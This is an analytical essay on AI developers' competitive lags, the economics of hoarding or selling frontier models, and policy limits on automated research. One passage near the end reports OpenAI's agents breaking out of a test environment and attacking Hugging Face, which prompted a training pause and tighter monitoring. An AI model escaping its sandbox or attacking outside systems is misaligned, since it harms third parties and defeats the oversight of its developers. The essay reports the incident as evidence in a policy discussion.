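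Anthropic's own index gives a larger jump, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, interprets as about six months of progress in two. Anthropic calculated that its models had begun improving between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the new trend. Such a wide range is to be expected when a single new model determines most of the result. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, which he considers more relevant to automated research.

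Part of the jump was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155 on Epoch's index, so Mythos Preview was about six points better. But a model OpenAI released in March had scored 158.6, so Anthropic led its nearest rival by only two or three points.

OpenAI matched the model 16 days after its announcement by releasing GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. Counting from when Anthropic began using its model internally, OpenAI was at most eight weeks behind, and probably less, because its staff also seem to have used GPT-5.5 before its release. Four months after the announcement, no other developer had a public model that scored above 158. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach 161 in late December 2026 and that Chinese developers as a group, whose common trend was slower, would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

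The match may also have been less complete than these scores suggest. The scores give little weight to the agent tasks where Mythos Preview stood out most, and Anthropic's index doesn't include OpenAI's models.

Extra compute is a plausible cause of the jump. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can bring forward some of its future progress with one unusually large training run, but it can't multiply the size of its runs by five every few months. The next record fits this explanation, since Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, only half a point above the trend line.

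AI agents probably contributed little to Mythos Preview. Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that the model itself made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times they reported, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic built Mythos Preview with the help of weaker models, which presumably added even less, too little to produce six months of progress in two. Anthropic also said that people had made the advances it could identify, without much help from AI, though it kept the details secret. The episode is therefore mainly evidence of how fast rivals match a large training run, and weaker evidence of how fast they would match a lead that came from automated research.

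Claude Fable 5.2 was a larger departure from the trend, although the jump attracted less attention. Its score of 174 in November was six points above the trend line, or about five months ahead, and at the very top of the range Epoch AI had projected. By then, agents were doing much more of the research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If agents caused the jump, they helped OpenAI about as much as Anthropic, since OpenAI had an equal model within days.

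### Older technologies

Rivals in other industries have usually taken longer. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American companies, found that rivals typically learn about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and about how it works within roughly a year. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), an earlier study of 48 new products by Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, found that to copy a product, an imitator on average spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

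The imitators Mansfield studied typically needed about two years to copy a product that had taken three to develop, even when they knew how it worked. By that standard, AI developers four to seven months behind are following very closely. One reason is that frontier developers work on similar models at the same time, while Mansfield's imitators often started from scratch. An AI developer that is behind is usually well into its own version before it learns anything about the leader's.

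In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when countries acquired strategically important technologies. Leads over the nearest rival mostly range from a few months to a few years. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

Even these lags depend on what counts as a match. An American flew into space 23 days after Yuri Gagarin, but he only went up and came down, whereas Gagarin had orbited the Earth. No American orbited the Earth until ten months after Gagarin. Similarly, two AI systems can get the same benchmark score even though one is more capable.

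Bostrom asked whether one project could complete the transition to superintelligence before a second one began it. If the transition takes days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough. If it takes many years, several projects will go through it together. With the lags measured in 2026, a transition of about a year would fall between these two cases. A rival five months behind would start well before the leader finished, but the leader could still get very far ahead in capability during the last five months of its transition.

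His examples are few and unusual. They are famous because at least two powerful states wanted the same thing badly enough to race for it, and most of them were secret government projects. Companies that sell their technology give rivals more to learn from. But a developer that kept its best models for its own research would be more like the Manhattan Project.

### Lags before and after automation

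Most of the data on AI lags comes from years when people did nearly all the research. China's average lag of seven months is based on data through December 2025, before agents made a large difference to any developer. It reflects how quickly people moved between companies, how soon leaders released their models and how much compute followers could buy. Anyone who uses it to forecast the lag in 2027 is assuming that these factors will stay roughly the same or that changes in them will cancel out.

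Lags showed no sign of growing in the first months of heavier automation. The use of agents in research rose steeply between January and August 2026, while most followers moved closer to the top of the index. But a research advantage takes time to appear in a released model. A discovery that agents made in June might reach customers in the autumn, so the August scores are too early to be strong evidence either way.

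Public scores also leave out the models that matter most. The true lag between two developers is

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

If the leader and the follower both hold their models back for two months, the gap between their public releases equals the real gap. If the leader waits five months and the follower releases at once, a public gap of five months means a real gap of ten. A leader that starts holding models back for longer will seem to be losing its lead, because followers keep releasing models while it releases nothing new.

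That may have happened in the summer of 2026. scaling01 argued in July that American developers were holding back their most capable models, and presumed that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6. If that was right, and GPT-6 was already as good as the Astra version released in September, then Kimi K3 was released about 12 points behind the best model in existence, rather than five. Chinese developers probably had better unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they test their models less thoroughly before release, which would make their delays shorter.

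The highest score among public models then rose by 11.5 points in five months, from Claude Fable 5 in June to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the earlier pace. A developer five months behind used to trail by about six points and now trails by more than 11. Google, Moonshot and the others would have to reach 174 by April 2027 to keep their lag at five months, which means improving twice as fast as the highest score did in 2025.

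## Whether the need for revenue and capital limits a lead

Improving twice as fast takes more chips, whether a developer is trying to catch up or to stay ahead. Developers pay for those chips by selling their models, which gives rivals something to use and learn from. A developer that keeps its models to itself earns nothing from them and may be unable to pay for its next round of research. This is a further argument for competitive smoothing, and it doesn't rely on leaks or shared talent.

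### To hoard or to sell

Kokotajlo claimed that a project could pull ahead by hoarding its innovations. Christiano replied that companies let others use their technology because the payments help them develop more of it. A project that refuses to sell has less money than its ordinary competitors, so it falls behind in compute and eventually in technology. Even a project whose technology made it far more productive than everyone else would grow faster by selling products, he argued, at least until it was a large part of the world economy.

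Kokotajlo answered that this is true only in the long run. In 2019 DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He expected that a company that seemed a few years away from human-level AI would easily find investors to cover its losses until then. He also doubted that a company could become dominant through sales, because long before that governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

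Kokotajlo then conceded part of Christiano's point. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, anyone rich enough to fund a secret project one year will be poor the next year compared with those who have been selling AI. The project would still have more innovations than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the funding. He suggested that hoarding could still work if AI research accelerated before the wider economy did, or if a government taxed the booming economy to fund a secret project.

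The first of these exceptions is narrower than it looks, because rivals' budgets can grow quickly while the wider economy does not. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026. A developer that had stopped selling in December would have faced a rival whose revenue had grown about fivefold by late May.

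### Whether investors can replace customers

OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. At that rate, OpenAI loses a billion dollars, as much as DeepMind lost in a year, in under nine days. The operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay and is not the same as cash spent, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

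Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was about $17 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The comparison favors Anthropic because it counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives Anthropic's projected operating profit for the second quarter. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives Anthropic's figures for 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* repeats OpenAI's from press reports.

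| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | nearly $4.6 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $20.9 billion | over $8 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Latest quarterly operating result | $10.9 billion loss (third quarter) | $0.6 billion profit (second quarter, projected) |

In 2025 both companies lost more than they earned, so investors can fund a frontier developer's losses for a while. But both companies had fast-growing sales, and a hoarder would be asking investors for more.

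OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, and customers paid nearly half. Without customers, it would need investors to cover all its costs, minus what it saved by not serving anyone. At that rate of spending, the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026 would last OpenAI about nine months. If its costs doubled every six months, 18 months of research without sales would take about $350 billion. That is more than a quarter of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

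Investors might pay that much if they believed the company was about to get far ahead of its competitors. But they would want evidence, and a company can't show a secret model to enough people to raise hundreds of billions without rivals hearing about it. A wealthy parent company is easier to convince in private. Google and Meta could probably fund a hoarding project for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic could.

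Long contracts make hoarding even riskier. Anthropic has committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely can't cancel, as Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. That is more than seven years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company can afford this only if its sales keep growing or investors stay confident in it.

Kokotajlo's answer therefore holds for about a year, not the several years he had in mind. That could still be enough, because a developer with automated research may get much further ahead in a year than DeepMind could have in 2019.

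### What customers cost in compute

Selling also takes chips away from research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As in Gan's model of a leader and a follower, compute doubles every six months, the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, and the whole path takes 18 months. Halving the research share would lengthen the path by only about four months.

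The same equations can show what the developer would gain by dropping its customers and giving their 45% to research. That gain depends on whether it could still pay for more chips.

| Policy | Compute doubles every | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep selling | 6 months | 18.0 |
| Stop selling | 6 months | 14.6 |
| Stop selling | 12 months | 17.6 |
| Stop selling | 24 months | 19.8 |
| Stop selling | Never | 23.0 |

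Hoarding saves more than three months for a developer with full investor support, but delays one that gets no new chips by five months. Hoarding breaks even when the developer's compute doubles about every 13 months, so a developer could let its compute growth slow a good deal and still benefit over this period. Christiano's argument becomes stronger the longer the race lasts, because the seller's compute keeps compounding.

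Anthropic would gain less from dropping its paying customers than the developer in the model would. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. Research, internal use and free users took the rest. If the rest was all research in 2026, dropping every paying customer would speed up research by about 17% under the square-root rule. The gain would be somewhat larger if free users took a substantial share.

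Those customers also pay for the research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter, four times as much as a year earlier. Its projected profit of $559 million, a margin of roughly 5%, implies revenue of about $11 billion. So customers who used around a quarter of the compute brought in about twice what all of it cost. Giving them up for a 17% speed-up would not be worthwhile unless the company expected to finish soon.

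A developer can also keep some compute for research without withdrawing its models from sale. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy because it values the extra research more than the revenue it gives up. OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have reduced the share of its compute spending that goes to research and development, from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025.

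### Selling a weaker model

The argument that selling exposes a lead assumes a developer has to sell its best model. In the discussion between Christiano and Kokotajlo, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that a company can charge for using its technology without revealing how to build it, as Google does with its search engine. Today's developers can go further by selling one model and doing research with a better one. Rivals can still distil the model on sale, but they can't learn directly from the one kept private.

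How capable a model a developer must sell depends on its competitors. Suppose its best internal model would score 185 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the best rival product scores 174. The developer can win customers with a model that scores 176 and keep the stronger one for internal use. If the rival releases a model that scores 180, the developer has to release something better or cut its price, but it can still withhold its best model. The larger its lead, the more capability it can withhold without losing much revenue.

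Commercial pressure is much stronger between developers with equally capable models. If two companies both have an internal model at 185, either can take customers from the other by releasing it first. OpenAI recovered in the third quarter with new models and lower prices while Anthropic's growth slowed, according to The Straits Times. The figures don't show how much the models and the prices each contributed, but customers evidently do switch. Competition thus forces disclosure mainly when a lead is already small. It puts much less pressure on a developer with a large lead, which needs only a fraction of that lead to stay ahead in the market.

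Some customers will pay a premium for a much better model, so a developer that holds back its best model forgoes that revenue. Selling a distilled version may reduce the loss, because it can give customers much of the original's skill at lower cost.

### Who keeps paying for the followers

The market can limit a leader only while its rivals have money. The same investors who might tire of a leader that keeps its AI to itself might also give up on the leader's rivals.

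A developer five months behind still has a product that many people want. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a UBS survey from June in which 60% of companies were limiting their spending on AI, and mentions a shift towards open and Chinese models. Customers who want something cheap and good enough can keep a developer that is behind in business for years.

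Suppliers have their own reasons to invest in more than one developer. They get some of the money back as sales, and they would rather sell to several developers than depend on one powerful buyer. Amazon, which sells compute to Anthropic, committed a further $25 billion of equity to the company in April, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Close to half of OpenAI's reported costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also a shareholder. This funding could support followers after ordinary investors lose interest, but it could also stop suddenly, since a supplier's own shareholders may object to financing purchases by a company that is unlikely to repay them.

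OpenAI's latest fundraising is only a mild test of whether investors will fund a developer that has fallen behind. Anthropic had overtaken it in valuation by late spring, but OpenAI was never far behind in capability and had strong new models by the time it sought money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Nobody has yet tested whether investors would put tens of billions of dollars into a frontier developer that was two years behind and falling further back.

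Expectations could decide the outcome if investors stopped funding a follower they thought couldn't catch up, because without their money it would be unable to. The leader might even get the chips that the follower cancelled or resold. A capability gap could cause this while the follower was still only a few months behind, if investors thought that a few months had become decisive.

### When leaders pull away and when followers close in

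Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied a similar contest in which two companies invest repeatedly, and asked whether the gap between them tends to grow or shrink. They found several effects, the main one being that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the companies' combined profits.

For example, suppose one company is a step ahead and the next improvement will either preserve its lead or let the follower catch up. The figures are profits in billions of dollars a year.

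| Market | Each if level | Leader | Follower | Leader's gain from staying ahead | Follower's gain from drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war between equals | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Different customers | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the price war, two equal companies drive down each other's profits. The leader would spend up to $7 billion a year to avoid that, while the follower would gain only $1 billion by catching up, so the leader tries harder and tends to pull away. If the companies serve different customers, they earn more in total when they are level ($10 billion) than when one leads ($9 billion), so the follower would gain more by catching up than the leader would lose.

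*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), by Cabral and Riordan, finds a related effect when a company's costs fall with every sale. The leader is often willing to charge less to win the next customer, because the sale lowers its own costs and keeps the follower from lowering theirs. But in their model costs eventually stop falling, so a follower that survives and keeps selling can match the leader's costs.

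*Investment and Market Dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) covers a broader class of cases. A leader tends to invest more than a follower if an improvement is worth more to a company that already has a better product or lower costs, and if one company's investment discourages the other's. The follower can invest more instead if it gets more improvement for the same money.

AI has features of both kinds of market. OpenAI's price cuts resemble the price war, which favours leaders. The shortage of compute helps followers, because a leader that can't serve everyone leaves customers for its rivals. If chips became plentiful, being level with rivals would probably become less profitable and staying ahead more valuable.

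Automated research also helps the leader, because a better private model yields more progress per dollar, but diffusion raises the follower's progress per dollar too, because the follower can copy the leader. All three economic models are about how much companies want to invest. Companies also have to find the money, and a follower with a lot to gain may be unable to borrow it.

### Advantage through deployment and reinvestment

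*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, adds money and hardware to the analysis. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economic bloc in technology, hardware and deployment (how much each economy uses AI). Better technology encourages deployment, experience from deployment improves the technology, and the extra income buys hardware. Meanwhile, technology spreads, markets fill up and the follower builds its own data centres.

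If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the two main gaps change as follows:

growth of technology gap = p × deployment gap − c × technology gap

growth of deployment gap = q × technology gap − d × deployment gap.

Here p is how strongly deployment improves technology, q is how strongly better technology increases deployment, and c and d are the rates at which the gaps would close without that feedback. When c and d are positive, the gaps shrink if c × d is greater than p × q, and grow if it is smaller. For example, if both gaps would halve every five years without the feedback, c and d would each be about 0.14 a year, and the lead would grow whenever p and q were both above 0.14.

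A shortage of hardware changes the loop, because income then matters more. If m is how strongly extra income adds to the hardware gap and h is the rate at which that gap would otherwise close, the lead grows when

p × m > c × (h − m).

Suppose c is 0.15 and h is 0.2. With m at 0.05, the lead grows only if p is above 0.45. Doubling m to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.15. A leader that can turn its income into chips quickly can therefore extend its lead even if it learns fairly little from its customers.

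The technology gap can also widen itself, for example when the leader's better AI does better research. In the equations, c is then negative, and the lead grows even if the leader learns nothing from deployment.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the uncertain quantities. The gaps closed in only about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs had a self-reinforcing technology gap. A longer head start made large gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

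These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap feeds on itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in five eighths of the range before the simulation began. The top of the range comes from

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5,

where 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software on a logarithmic scale and automation makes it four times as fast. The 0.5 is the assumed share of software progress that matters for the wider economy, and the 0.25 is the share of the speed-up that remains as a gap after diffusion. No measurement supports that quarter, and whether anything remains after diffusion is exactly what competitive smoothing disputes.

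The model also fits countries better than companies. Competing companies can raise money from the same investors and rent chips from the same suppliers, so a follower's spending depends less on its own income than a country's does. If investors stopped funding the follower, m would matter much more, and the company would be in the position of Sytsma's poorer bloc.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper the AI developer published in May, describes how a lead compounds. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. "Compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", Anthropic writes, and then into a durable lead. The paper argues that the United States and its allies could secure a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028, partly because Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute.

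In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of American companies lead together. Anthropic doesn't argue that one of them will escape competition from the others. It also doesn't expect their lead over China to grow without help, since it wants the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and act against distillation. In the unfavourable scenario, those routes remain open and China stays only months behind.

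The paper is good evidence that a leading developer takes compounding seriously. It is weak evidence that compounding is under way, because it describes a mechanism without measuring its strength and because Anthropic gains commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

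### Limits that don't come from the market

Some limits would hold back even a developer with unlimited money. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models. Early evidence of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability then led to further internal security restrictions.

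The pause didn't stop OpenAI from taking first place among public models in September, so its effect on the company's position was either small or temporary. Pachocki expects larger effects in future. He wrote that AI progress would increasingly depend on confidence in monitoring, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. If the most capable models are also the hardest to monitor, the leader will reach this limit first and followers will have time to narrow the gap.

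Delaying a model's release, unlike pausing training, can lengthen a developer's private lead. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases and limited access so that safety measures could keep up. If its own researchers use a model during such a delay, Anthropic's research continues while rivals wait for access.

Companies are unlikely to slow down much on their own. In Gan's model of three competing developers, each gains from finishing earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds. They finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to research. The numbers are illustrative, but the incentive doesn't depend on them.

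*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals, includes rules that would act directly on private inputs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes four of its options:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier capabilities, with all compute going to customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, 70% and 25% in the example
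- a delay of nine months before a developer may use a model for AI research
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

The nine-month delay would do the most to restore competitive smoothing, because by the time a developer could use its model for research, rivals would often be able to buy it or have built one as good. The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of compute for capability research. Under the assumptions of Gan's single-developer model, that would lengthen the 18 months to about 33. Both rules would need inspectors who could tell what a company was using its chips and models for. A rule that covered only some developers would mainly help those it didn't cover.

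Existing arrangements are much weaker. Under a White House accord from September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and accept independent audits, according to Gan, but the accord sets no rules for how they divide their compute. That July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the government to build the ability to slow automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting danger thresholds for automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources towards safety or towards getting existing AI into wider use. Wider use would give customers, and probably rivals, more of the leader's AI capabilities.

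Fist and colleagues also warn that automation could widen the gap between a company's internal models and public ones, and concentrate power in the company. They recommend more transparency, which would at least let a government see such a gap. But some of their other recommendations, such as protecting model weights better and acting against distillation, would make it harder for foreign followers to catch up.

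In Sytsma's model, intervention works better early. A follower that acted strongly against the leader's technology, deployment and hardware once the income gap reached fivefold avoided a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where the technology gap wasn't self-reinforcing. Where it was, the same action succeeded in only 12% of cases, and acting before the income gap reached fivefold raised that to about a quarter.

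A government could also remove the market's limit. If it funded a secret project by taxing the AI industry, as Kokotajlo suggested, the project's budget would grow with the industry. Christiano accepted that a major power might gain a technological lead and eventually be able to win a war easily. His argument that developers who keep their best models to themselves run out of money applies to companies, but a company that a government funds no longer has to choose between keeping its best model and paying for the next one.
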